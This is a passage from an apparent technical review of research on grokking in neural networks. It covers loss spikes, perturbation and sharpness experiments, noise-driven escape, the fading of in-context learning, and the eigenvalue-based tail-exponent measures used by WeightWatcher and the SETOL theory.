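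In these 15 runs, networks with larger spikes before grokking tended to grok later (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.06). Itin points out that part of this correlation is automatic, because a network that takes longer to grok has more time to produce a large spike. The result is weak evidence that spikes delay generalization, and no evidence that they speed it up.

None of the 15 runs without weight decay grokked, although their spikes were often far larger. One reached a training loss of 546, whereas assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives 4.7. Test accuracy never exceeded 27%, which a lookup table could reach by ignoring the order of the two numbers. These runs may have been too short, since the division network of Thilak and colleagues began to generalize only after 100,000 steps.

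With weight decay, the largest loss spike in any run was 0.71, far below the loss from guessing, so these networks never lost everything they had learned. The median final test accuracy was 1.00 for every optimizer, so most networks must have recovered from any dip after grokking. Itin does not report the lowest test accuracy between grokking and the end of training.

### Spikes near the critical dataset size

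The behavior of Varma and colleagues' semi-grokked networks looks more like alternation. Besides the unexplained spikes in test accuracy, training loss fluctuated within a fixed range in the run that ended at 83%. Slingshots are an unlikely cause, because most of their runs had none. Noise from random batches can't be the cause either, because they computed every step on the whole training set.

The spikes may instead reflect how sensitive test accuracy is to the balance between the two circuits. Suppose that on unseen pairs the generalizing circuit gives the right answer a score of 10.5 and the memorizing circuit gives some wrong answer a score of 10, so the network gets these pairs right. If the first score falls by 10%, to 9.45, the network gets them all wrong, even though the generalizing circuit is nearly as strong as before. In real networks the scores vary across pairs, so accuracy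 would change less abruptly, but it could still rise and fall repeatedly while both circuits remain.

True alternation would need something that repeatedly pushes the network out of each solution. Gradient flow can't do this because it never increases the objective, but large steps, rounding errors and random batches can raise it temporarily. Even then, if one solution is clearly better, the network should spend nearly all its time there. Alternation is therefore most plausible near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient.

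### Measuring both circuits through a dip

To prove that a network alternates between the two circuits, researchers would have to measure the strength of both at short intervals before, during and after a dip. For modular addition, they could split the network's scores into the trigonometric part and the rest. If the network switched circuits, the trigonometric part would shrink and the rest would grow while training accuracy stayed near 100%, and later the reverse would happen. The pattern would also have to repeat, because a single loss and recovery could be an accident.

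If the network was only disturbed, the trigonometric part should remain largely intact while something else temporarily interferes. Applying Liu and Lu's filtering method in the middle of a dip in test accuracy could test this.

Different networks settle on different frequencies, so the frequencies after the recovery also help show whether a network kept its old solution. It probably did if they are the same as before, and it has learned another solution if they are new, though test accuracy is the same in both cases.

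Varma and colleagues used measures of each circuit's strength to analyse ungrokking, but they do not report applying them to the spikes in semi-grokking. Thilak and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Itin tracked losses and accuracies through spikes, and the first two groups also tracked the weights and features of the last layers, but none of them report measuring the two circuits separately. Their results make brief disturbances the more likely explanation for slingshots, because the model also gets training examples wrong during the spikes and test accuracy keeps its gains afterwards. A real alternation between the two circuits remains possible for the spikes in semi-grokking.

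## Tests that disturb the network

A direct way to test stability is to disturb training and see whether it still leads to the same solution. In the largest experiment of this kind, Lin and Wang (*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*) started 239,260 disturbed runs from 70 ordinary ones, briefly changing the weight decay of networks that had not yet grokked.

### Branched runs before grokking

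Each network learned one of three tasks: whether two numbers are both even or both odd, sparse parity, or addition modulo 67. Once a network had fitted its training data, Lin and Wang saved the complete state of training, including the optimizer's running averages, every 25 epochs. From each saved state they started ten branches, in which they raised or lowered weight decay, normally between 1.5 and 5, by up to 0.25 for 500 epochs and then restored it. The largest increase would by itself have shrunk the weights by an extra 12%.

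In one run on the even-or-odd task, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at around epoch 9,600. Brief changes in weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of generalization unpredictably. From about epoch 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance level, brief increases consistently made the network generalize earlier and brief decreases made it generalize later. Larger changes had larger effects.

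To compare solutions, Lin and Wang took the weights of each branch and of the ordinary run when each first reached 95% test accuracy. They measured the test loss at 51 points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. If both ends have a loss of 0.2 and the loss halfway is 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.3. A barrier near zero means a low-loss path connects the two solutions.

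The barrier was lower for later pulses and approached zero well before test accuracy rose. In the even-or-odd task, the barrier dropped at about the time the shifts became orderly. From then on, a pulse could still change when the network generalized but could do little to move it to a separate solution.

Late branches had less time to drift away from the ordinary run, which could also lower the barrier. Lin and Wang therefore compared pulses only 500 epochs apart in three runs and followed the networks for several thousand epochs. After the earlier pulses, the branches moved in visibly different directions, while after the later ones their paths largely overlapped. Lack of time is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the comparison used only a two-dimensional projection.

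The network thus approaches the solution as if moving towards an attractor, but the experiment doesn't show that it stays there. Every pulse came before generalization, and the comparison used the first moment of high accuracy. Lin and Wang also selected sparse parity runs in a way that favoured stable ones. They kept only 24 of 508, and one requirement was that test accuracy never fell on its way from 60% to 99%. But they didn't screen the modular addition runs, which showed the same pattern.

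### Disturbing a network that has grokked

Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, disturbed networks after they had grokked. Xu trained a small transformer to report how deeply nested each position in a string of parentheses is. It grokked with a weight decay of 1 but never without weight decay. Xu then continued training a grokked network at four strengths of weight decay.

With weight decay unchanged, test accuracy was 0.982 and the overall size of the weights was 15.3. Without weight decay, the weights grew to 40.4 but test accuracy was still 0.973. The network needed weight decay to find the solution, but did not lose it as soon as weight decay was removed. This is compatible with the late collapse that Prakash and Martin found without weight decay, because that collapse took millions of steps.

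Xu also moved the weights along the main direction in which training had recently been changing them, and the outputs barely changed. But deleting the part of the attention weights that lay along the top two such directions cut accuracy by 0.58 on average, while deleting the part along two random directions had no effect.

Xu concludes that the network depends on how the main direction is oriented but not on movement along it. There may be a simpler explanation. Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, so a direction in which it dominates the updates lies partly along the weights. Deleting that direction can remove a large part of the weights, whereas deleting two random directions among many thousands removes almost none of them. The small movements are therefore a better test of stability than the deletions, and the network withstood them.

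### Sharpness and the step-size limit

The sharpness of a solution is the curvature of the training loss in its steepest direction. Plain gradient descent with step size η cannot settle in a solution sharper than 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Each step halves the distance to the minimum if the curvature is 15, but increases it by half if the curvature is 25.

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, use a version of this limit for AdamW:

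sharpness < (2/η) × (√v + ε)

Here v is the running average of the squared gradient. At their learning rate of 0.0001, the limit is 20 if √v is 0.001 and 0.2 if √v is 0.00001 (ignoring ε). They argue that the generalizing solution to modular addition is sharper than the memorizing one, because the trigonometric method needs waves to cancel and reinforce each other precisely. If so, a network could settle into the generalizing solution only after fluctuating gradients had raised the limit far enough.

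Their main evidence is a network trained on addition modulo 41, whose sharpness reached 721 times its initial limit. But they calculated that limit from ε alone, as if the gradients were zero. The ratio shows that the solution would be unstable if the gradients vanished, but it doesn't show that the solution is sharper than the memorizing one.

If they are right, a generalizing solution could be precarious. Noise would tend to push the network towards flatter solutions, which here would be the memorizing ones. Better fitting could also undermine the solution, because shrinking gradients lower the limit again. *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) disagrees about which solution is flatter. It argues that gradient noise makes networks drift towards low curvature, which goes with better generalization, and so grokked networks rarely "un-grok".

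Xu measured lower curvature in the generalizing network. It was 0.08 along the main update direction of the grokked parentheses network and up to 1.84 in a memorizing one. However, Xu measured only a few directions, and sharpness is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction of all. The memorizing network was also trained without weight decay, which matters because sharpness depends on the scale of the weights as well as on what the network computes. For example, suppose a model outputs u·v and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) both give the correct output of 1, but their sharpness is 2 and 4.25 respectively.

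Acharya and Dhakal also trained networks with gradient descent plus random noise of equal strength in every direction. Some reached 60–80% test accuracy, better than without noise, but none generalized perfectly within a million steps. They conclude that grokking needs the uneven noise that AdamW produces. These networks had not grokked beforehand, so the experiment tests whether noise helps a network find a generalizing solution, but not whether it destroys an existing one. A more direct test would be to add gradually stronger noise to a grokked network and to a memorizing one, and record which loses its solution first.

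### Whether noise-driven escape can run backwards

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters to learn two features of its data. From random starting weights, it learned both within about 10 epochs. When it started in a state that contained only the stronger feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the weaker one. The escape time depended on the learning rate almost exactly as the theory predicts.

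Noise can in principle push a network over a barrier from either side. In Ersoy and Wiesner's model, the objective for a single feature is

½(w − s)² + (3β/2) × w^(2/3)

where s is the feature's strength in the data, w is the strength the network has learned, and β is the strength of regularization. For s = 0.8 and β below 0.351, this has one minimum at w = 0, where the feature is missing, and another where the network has learned it. The formula gives these barriers between them:

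| β | Barrier to learning the feature | Barrier to losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| 0.295 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.028 | 0.009 |

Escape time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. At β = 0.25, if the barrier slows learning the feature by a factor of 100, it slows losing it by a factor of about 100 million, so the feature is safe in practice. For β between 0.295 and 0.351, the more accurate state is metastable, so noise should eventually push the network out of it.

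The reported runs don't fit this calculation well. Ersoy and Wiesner give β as 0.32, where losing the feature should be easier than learning it, yet their networks learned it. One of their captions gives β as 0.03, which would make learning easier. They also did not start networks in the accurate state and wait to see whether they left it.

*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) reaches a very different conclusion about the same type of network. For matrix completion with small random batches, it proves that training can jump to a solution of lower rank but never back, provided the weight decay and learning rate are small enough. A jump can happen when, by chance, the batches come from only a few columns of the matrix for a long time, while weight decay erases what the network has learned about the others. Once a pattern has become weak enough, weight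 decay shrinks it faster than the data can rebuild it.

These jumps first help generalization and later harm it. A network whose solution has too high a rank fits the known entries but fills in the missing ones wrongly, and a jump to the right rank corrects this. But if training continues indefinitely, the network ends at rank 1 or below, so a generalizing solution of rank 3 is only metastable. A network that falls below the right rank also stops fitting its training data, which distinguishes this loss of generalization from anti-grokking.

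Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the wait could be extremely long. For a 20 × 20 matrix with a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10^10,000 chance of falling to rank 2 within some 10,000 steps. It also assumes that every step draws an example independently. Ordinary training goes through all the examples in each epoch, which may prevent the jumps altogether.

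They did observe jumps on a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry, using strong weight decay and a high learning rate. A jump to rank 1 came at about step 2,000. Runs that they branched off before this jump, with weaker weight decay and a lower learning rate, failed to recover the missing entry, while those branched off after it succeeded.

The theory behind noise-driven escape treats the noise as random pushes that can go in any direction, which makes every jump possible. Wang and Jacot show that this approximation can be wrong about which jumps are possible. Their theorem does not directly contradict the upward jumps of Ersoy and Wiesner, whose weight decay and learning rate may have been too large for the theorem to apply. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers another account, in which memorization resembles a rapidly cooled glass and generalization resembles that glass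 slowly relaxing to a more stable state. If this is right, the relaxation gives no reason to expect a return to memorization.

### Internal changes after test accuracy has settled

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) measured how long a network's internal representation keeps changing after grokking, using the effective rank of the embedding. This is roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent its input numbers. If the embedding's squared strength is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If there are only two directions and one has 90% of the squared strength, the effective rank is about 1.4.

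Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the overall size of the weights at different fixed values. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, the effective rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% and about 7 at the end. The rank typically took another 18,000 steps to approach its final value, about as long as grokking had taken. By the end, test accuracy was 100% in every setting where the rank had collapsed.

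The effective rank also kept falling in a one-layer transformer, though by less. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, delayed the fall, so 25% of it was complete at grokking, compared with 87% without layer normalization. In some networks with weak weight decay, the rank settled at about 22 and much later collapsed to about 4, while the overall size of the weights roughly doubled. A long plateau in an internal measure therefore does not prove that training has reached a final state.

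Xu found a different change in the parentheses network, which kept its information about nesting depth after grokking but encoded it less linearly. A linear formula recovered the depth less accurately from the network's internal signals, but a small neural network could still recover it almost perfectly. Removing weight decay made the depth easy to recover with a linear formula again.

These changes show that a grokked network does not stay fixed, but its solution may still be stable. Many sets of weights can compute the same answers, and training can move the network among them without affecting test accuracy.

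### Seeds and rounding errors

Tiny numerical differences can also decide whether a network groks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani trained his 12,000-parameter network on addition modulo 10 from each of 300 random seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects rounding. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

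Using four threads instead of one changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. The best test accuracy fell from 0.80 to zero with one seed and rose from 0.25 to 1.00 with another. The overall success rate hardly changed, as 74 runs grokked with one thread and 81 with four, a difference well within chance. Switching from a processor to a graphics card changed 19 of 100 outcomes, again with almost no effect on the total number of runs that grokked.

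A single pair of runs is weak evidence that an intervention caused or prevented grokking, since a meaningless change can also cause or prevent it. Ootani at first saw the success rate drop from 95% to 55% with a different thread count, but the difference disappeared when he compared many matched seeds. The same caution applies to experiments on lasting generalization that use one or a few seeds.

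He counted a run as successful if its test accuracy ever reached 70%, so his results cover whether networks reach the generalizing solution, not whether they keep it. To test whether rounding can destroy a solution, an experiment would need to start many runs from the same grokked networks, change only the number of threads, and compare test accuracy throughout the rest of training.

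## In-context learning that appears and then fades

The best-studied parallel outside the standard grokking tasks involves in-context learning, in which a network answers a question using examples in its input, without changing its weights. Given the input "dax: 1, wug: 0, dax: ?", the network can find the earlier "dax" and copy its label. In-weights learning instead uses labels that the network stored in its weights during training.

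In-context learning is the generalizing strategy here because copying the label of a matching example in the context works for any class, including new classes and old ones with new labels. In-weights learning is the memorizing strategy. It relies on stored labels, which don't help with classes the network has never seen and are wrong for classes whose labels have changed.

### A task that allows both strategies

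In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. (This is a different Singh from the one behind the distillation experiments.) Each input had eight labelled images and one unlabelled image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, and three all showed a second character. Every character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching image or recall it from earlier training.

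To test in-context learning, the researchers showed four images each of two characters and randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1, so stored labels were useless and guessing would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they used sequences in which none of the other eight images showed the ninth image's character.

The standard network had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 characters for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked after step 500,000, where Stephanie Chan and others had stopped training in 2022 with the same settings. It then gradually disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give a number for the peak. On this test, a network that had completely lost in-context learning would score 50%.

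In-context learning did not last longer in deeper networks. An 18-layer network had a lower peak accuracy than the standard network, and accuracy declined at a similar rate at every depth. Wider networks had higher peaks and slower declines, as did networks trained on more characters. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each worked better than 1,600 characters with 160 each. In-context learning also faded whenever it appeared in networks trained on word vectors from the LLaMA language models instead of images.

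### How close the parallel is

As in anti-grokking, the network loses a generalizing strategy even though the source of its training data has not changed and its training accuracy stays at 100%. It almost never sees the same input twice, because it trains on at most 1.6 billion of about 10²⁷ possible inputs. But the same 32,000 images recur with the same labels, so it has many chances to memorize them.

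Grokking begins with a long period of memorization, whereas here in-context learning comes first and does not require a memorizing plateau. In this respect, the pattern is closer to misgrokking than to grokking.

The loss of generalization is also narrower than in modular addition. A network that has lost in-context learning still does well on new inputs of the kind it trained on. It fails only when the labels change or the characters are new, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not reveal the problem.

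*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of fading in a task closer to the usual grokking experiments. The networks had to infer a rule of the form ax + by modulo p from examples in the input, and were tested on values of a and b absent from training. Networks needed at least two transformer blocks to generalize to new rules. In deeper networks this ability was temporary, so training had to stop early to preserve it.

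### What replaces in-context learning

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyze in detail. Each input contained only two labelled images of characters, followed by one for the network to label. They found that the strategy the network uses after the fading is a hybrid, in which it recalls a character's label from training but can give that label only if it appears in the input.

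Suppose that character X always had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, and a test input swaps their labels. A network that learns from context labels X as 25, while the late network labels it 24, as in training. When the input contained the right label but no matching image, the late network chose correctly between the two labels in the input 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing, its accuracy was 0.08% even after a run 16 times as long, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels.

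In both strategies, the second layer finds the right label in the input and copies it. They differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches each image to the label after it, so the second layer can look for a matching image. In the hybrid strategy, each label position attends mainly to itself, and the second layer matches the new image to the label directly. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training inputs while the first layer gradually changed roles.

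Swapping layers between saved copies of the network supports this account. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier copies with the one from the end of training, copies from nearly every stage behaved as they had before. When they instead froze the first part of the network partway through training, the later change in strategy did not happen.

Sharing a layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the trained second layer of a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. "Coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation in the second layer and competition in the first. But cooperation may depend on the task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that in-weights learning delays in-context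 learning in another two-layer transformer, which had to complete pairs of tokens.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues summarize the process in a small model whose objective is

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × C

E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, E₂ is the error of the hybrid, and C is a penalty for using the first layer in both ways. The two strategies share some parameters, but the hybrid has more of its own, so it takes longer to learn. If μ is zero, perfecting either strategy reduces the product to zero, so whichever is learned first persists. If μ is positive, only the hybrid can reduce it to zero. In simulations with μ = 0.1, the in-context strategy was almost fully learned and then disappeared.

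The preference, the difference in speed and the sharing are all built into this model, so its fit to the curves is weak evidence. But the model also led Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues to try removing whatever puts in-context learning at a disadvantage. In the original data, the matching image is usually a different drawing of the same character, which makes matching imprecise. They made it identical to the image the network had to label and left the labels unchanged. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network, although the comparison run ended before in-context learning had completely faded.

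In-context learning may return even after it is completely lost. It faded and later returned in an experiment that added MLP layers (which process each position of the input separately) and used only five images per character.

### Whether weight decay preserves it

Varma and colleagues suggested that circuit efficiency explains why regularization protects in-context learning. Because copying from context is a generalizing algorithm, with enough data it should need smaller weights than memorizing, so weight decay should favour it.

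In experiments on Omniglot, Singh, Chan and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights. Stronger penalties slowed the decline of in-context learning. At strengths up to about 0.0001, the decline could disappear within the length of the runs, and in-weights learning appeared and faded instead. With still stronger penalties, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed, probably because the network could no longer fit its task well.

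Weight decay slowed the fading when applied to the MLP layers or to the part that processes the images, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Attention layers do the matching and copying, while MLP layers are thought to store much of what a transformer memorizes.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a case where weight decay causes the fading. Their network had one attention layer followed by an MLP, and in-context learning faded only if they regularized the attention layer more heavily than the MLP. They explain this with a simplified model in which the two parts work independently and add up their scores. Once in-context learning has developed, its strength w minimizes approximately

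c × e^(−w) + (λ/2) × w²

Here λ is the penalty on w, and c is the error the MLP would have on its own, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes. The best w satisfies w·e^w = c/λ. With λ = 0.001, w is 5.2 when c is 1, 1.7 when c is 0.01, and 0.6 when c is 0.001. As the MLP memorizes more, the in-context part reduces the error less, so the penalty favors a smaller w. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning stays.

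This result is compatible with the efficiency argument, which assumes that weight decay acts equally on all weights. Weight decay on the attention layer alone penalizes the weights used for generalizing but not those used for memorizing. Weight decay therefore preserves in-context learning only if it penalizes the weights used for memorizing strongly enough.

More seriously, neither the efficiency argument nor Nguyen and Reddy's model explains why the Omniglot networks lost in-context learning without any weight decay. The shared layers described in *Strategy Coopetition* probably explain this loss. If the first layer has to lose one function to gain another, improving the late strategy damages the early one even when large weights aren't penalized. The generalizing circuit also develops faster here, whereas it is the slower one in Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking.

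Nobody seems to have compared how large the weights must be for the two strategies to score equally well. Singh, Chan and colleagues inferred that in-context learning needs smaller weights from the fact that the penalty preserved it, so using that inference to explain why the penalty worked would be circular. The identical-image experiment is also ambiguous, because an exact match is more accurate but may also require smaller attention weights. One could test this directly by training a separate network for each strategy, on data that permit only that strategy, and comparing the networks' weights.

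### Fading as the end of underfitting

Other explanations don't rely on weight decay. Chan, Chen and colleagues analysed a model with a gate that selects the more accurate of two predictors, one using in-context learning and the other using in-weight learning (*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, 2024). The in-context predictor is more accurate while a class is still rare in the training data, but loses this advantage once the network has seen enough examples to predict the label from its weights.

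Several studies use in-context linear regression, where the best memorizing and generalizing solutions are known exactly. Each input contains pairs (x, y) that follow y = t·x plus noise, where t is a hidden list of numbers drawn from a fixed set of M training tasks. The network must predict y for a new x. The generalizing solution estimates t from the pairs by ridge regression, a standard method that works for any t. The memorizing solution averages the M stored tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs. For any finite M, the memorizing solution has the lower expected training error.

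Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with M from 1 to 32,768. At intermediate values, the error on new tasks fell as the network approached ridge regression and then rose as it specialized. They explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution after n examples is roughly the one with the smallest value of

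n × loss + complexity × ln n

If the memorizing solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its complexity is 100 higher, the generalizing solution is preferred until n reaches about 117,000. Measurements of complexity support this account, though gradient training is not Bayesian inference and n corresponds only loosely to training time.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same rise and fall in kernel machines, which combine fixed features and so cannot develop circuits. As the number of training examples grows, these machines learn the memorizing solution piece by piece, starting with the simplest polynomial terms. The terms up to degree three happen to be close to ridge regression. On this account, the machine generalizes because it has not yet finished fitting its training tasks, and generalization fades as it fits them more closely.

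The theory predicts that memorization depends on the finer statistics of the training tasks. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by removing those statistics while keeping the number of tasks the same, and the transformers memorized the tasks much later. Having enough data may therefore be too crude a condition for generalization to last, because a network can memorize one set of tasks sooner than another of the same size.

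Some networks may never reach the memorizing stage. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. For intermediate K, the network generalized to new chains for a while and then memorized the training chains. The generalizing period grew roughly as 1/(K* − K)², where K* is an upper threshold, so halving the distance to the threshold made the period about four times as long. Extrapolating from finite runs, Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above K* the network generalizes indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve that many chains.

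### Evidence from language models

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, measured a related fading as real language models trained. They examined saved copies of MultiBERT, a set of published models trained on books and Wikipedia, using sentences such as "The dog is happy". In some sentences they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so only position showed which was which. They then used a simple classifier to try to tell the noun from the adjective using the model's internal signals.

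Averaged over three training runs, its accuracy on the random vectors rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. The researchers saw a similar loss in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next word. The use of context for ordinary words also declined, but much more slowly. In sentences with two words swapped, such as "The happy is dog", the later models relied increasingly on each word's usual role instead of its position.

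The random-vector test is stricter than the one on Omniglot, which gave familiar characters new labels. As a model trains, its real word vectors may become less like random ones, so it could fail on the random vectors and still use context well for any real word. These results therefore don't show that language models lose in-context learning in general.

In small models trained on an artificial version of this task, the weight penalty that had worked on Omniglot did not preserve the ability to handle random vectors. Resetting all the word vectors every 1,000 steps preserved it, because the models could no longer rely on what the vectors stored. When Anand and colleagues stopped the resets after an initial period, the models then memorized common words but could still use context for new ones.

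## How weight spectra are measured

Every loss of generalization described so far was found using test data. Prakash and Martin want to detect it from the weights alone, which would also work for published models whose users have neither the training data nor earlier saved copies. In each layer, they measure the tail exponent, which describes how widely the largest eigenvalues are spread, and count the correlation traps, which are eigenvalues that stay unusually large after the weights have been shuffled. Both measurements come from WeightWatcher, an open-source program by Charles Martin, who also co-wrote the theory behind them.

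### From weights to eigenvalues

A layer's weights form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, turned on its side if necessary so that N is at least M. WeightWatcher calculates the matrix

X = (W-transpose × W) / N

and its M eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue belongs to one direction in the layer's input space. It equals the squared length of the layer's output for an input of length 1 in that direction, divided by N, so large eigenvalues mark the directions that the layer amplifies most.

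Suppose a 2 × 2 layer has the weights 3, 1, 0 and 0. If the 3 and the 1 are in different rows and different columns, the eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5. If they are in the same row, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The eigenvalues add up to 5 in both cases because their sum depends only on the squares of the weights, but the individual eigenvalues also depend on where the weights are.

### Fitting the tail exponent

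In a trained layer, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. WeightWatcher fits a power law to this upper tail, with the density of eigenvalues falling as λ^(−α) above a starting value λ_min. The share of tail eigenvalues larger than k times λ_min is then k^(1−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. For k = 10, this share is 1% if α is 3, 10% if α is 2, and 32% if α is 1.5.

For a given start, the program finds α by maximum likelihood, which selects the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. With n eigenvalues in the tail, the result is

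α = 1 + n / [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + ln(λ₂/λ_min) + … + ln(λₙ/λ_min)]

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the tail starting at 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and α is 1.96. If the tail starts at 2 instead, only three eigenvalues remain and α is 2.44.

To choose where the tail starts, the program tries many candidates and fits α for each. For each fit, it compares the share of tail eigenvalues below each value with the share the fitted power law predicts. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and the program keeps the start with the smallest distance. In the example, the distance is 0.25 for a start at 1 and 0.33 for a start at 2, so the program would keep the start at 1 and report an α of 1.96.

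### What the exponent is supposed to reveal

The usual interpretation of these exponents comes from heavy-tailed self-regularization, a theory that Martin and Michael Mahoney developed from observations of trained networks. According to this theory, a layer with an exponent above about 5 or 6 is close to random and has learned little. A layer with an exponent between 2 and that limit is well trained, with 2 as the ideal, and a layer with an exponent below 2 has overfitted its training data. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* describes 2 as a hard cutoff and the upper limit as looser.

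The thresholds come from an analogy with matrices whose entries are drawn independently from a power law. If the density of the entries falls off as 1/x^(μ+1), the spectrum of an infinitely large matrix has a tail exponent of 1 + μ/2. This exponent is 2 when μ = 2, and the entries have infinite variance when μ is below 2. The upper threshold corresponds to μ = 4, where the formula gives 3, but Martin and Hinrichs (2025) explain in *SETOL* that fits to matrices of realistic size give larger values, up to about 6. They add that an exponent above 6 is uninformative because so little of the tail remains.

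Martin and Hinrichs find that a Laplace distribution, which has much lighter tails than the distribution of these random entries, almost always describes the weights of trained layers well. They attribute the heavy tail of the spectrum to correlations that the layer learned, and warn against taking the analogy with random matrices too far.

The thresholds therefore come mainly from observation. Martin and Hinrichs report exponents between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained networks, and rarely find values below 2 in the best published models. They acknowledge that a theory built on such models may not describe worse ones. An exponent outside the range is also only weak evidence that a layer is faulty, because some layers of good networks fall outside it too.

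Martin and Hinrichs compared the language models Falcon-40b and Llama-65b. Every layer in Falcon had an exponent between 2 and 6, while Llama had many layers above 6 and a few below 2. They suggest that the layers above 6 had learned too little and that those below 2 were compensating, at a cost to performance. This interpretation assumes that the thresholds are valid, so testing them would require independent evidence that the unusual layers made Llama worse.

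Prakash and Martin note that an exponent near 2 does not guarantee good generalization, and that some very well-trained models have layers with exponents far above 2.

### The argument for an exponent of 2

SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning) is an attempt to explain why the exponent should be related to test accuracy. It treats a trained layer as a teacher and considers all the student matrices that resemble it. Averaging how well these students match the teacher gives the layer's "quality", an estimate of its contribution to test accuracy. In the final formula, quality depends only on the layer's eigenvalues.

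Deriving that formula requires strong assumptions. Martin and Hinrichs treat the layers as statistically independent and replace the nonlinear activation with one that leaves its input unchanged. They use two approximations from statistical physics and assume that the part of the layer that generalizes lies in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. They also assume that two terms in the calculation vary independently, which they say is purely for mathematical convenience.

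The calculation switches from averaging over the students' weights to averaging over their correlation matrices. This change of variables introduces a determinant, the product of the eigenvalues in the tail. SETOL requires this product to equal 1 on a fixed scale, so the term it adds disappears. Martin and Hinrichs list setting the determinant to 1 as a simplifying assumption, although Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, describes the requirement as derived.

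Even if the requirement holds, it does not determine the exponent. The eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25 have a product of 1, and so do 100, 1 and 0.01, which are far more spread out. Martin and Hinrichs say that SETOL does not require an exponent of 2 for the best quality. They conjecture that an ideal layer has an exponent near 2 and meets the product condition, and report that in a small three-layer network the two conditions coincided just before accuracy began to fall. It is unclear why they should coincide. The conditions measure eigenvalues on different scales, and Martin calls the agreement between those scales an open question.

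Martin adds a more direct argument for 2, based on how much different parts of the tail contribute to the sum of the eigenvalues. If the density is C × λ^(−α), the eigenvalues between Λ and 10Λ contribute

C × ∫ λ^(1−α) dλ, taken from Λ to 10Λ

For α = 2 this equals C × ln 10 for any Λ, so the eigenvalues from 1 to 10 contribute as much as those from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. For α = 3, each tenfold band contributes a tenth as much as the one below it, and for α = 1.5 it contributes about 3.2 times as much.

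When the exponent is below 2, a few of the largest eigenvalues can dominate the sum. Martin argues that the layer's behaviour then depends too much on the particular training sample, because averaging over many directions no longer evens out that sample's random features. When the exponent is well above 2, the large eigenvalues contribute little, so the layer has learned only weak correlations. He proposes that learning is best when the exponent is 2.

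The calculation about bands is correct, but its link to test accuracy is a proposal. The proposal uses the average eigenvalue in the tail as a stand-in for quality, keeping only the first term of a longer series. Also, a boundary beyond which averages become unreliable is not necessarily the best place to be, and there is an equally good argument for staying safely above it. Martin says the argument identifies a boundary but does not prove that training settles there.

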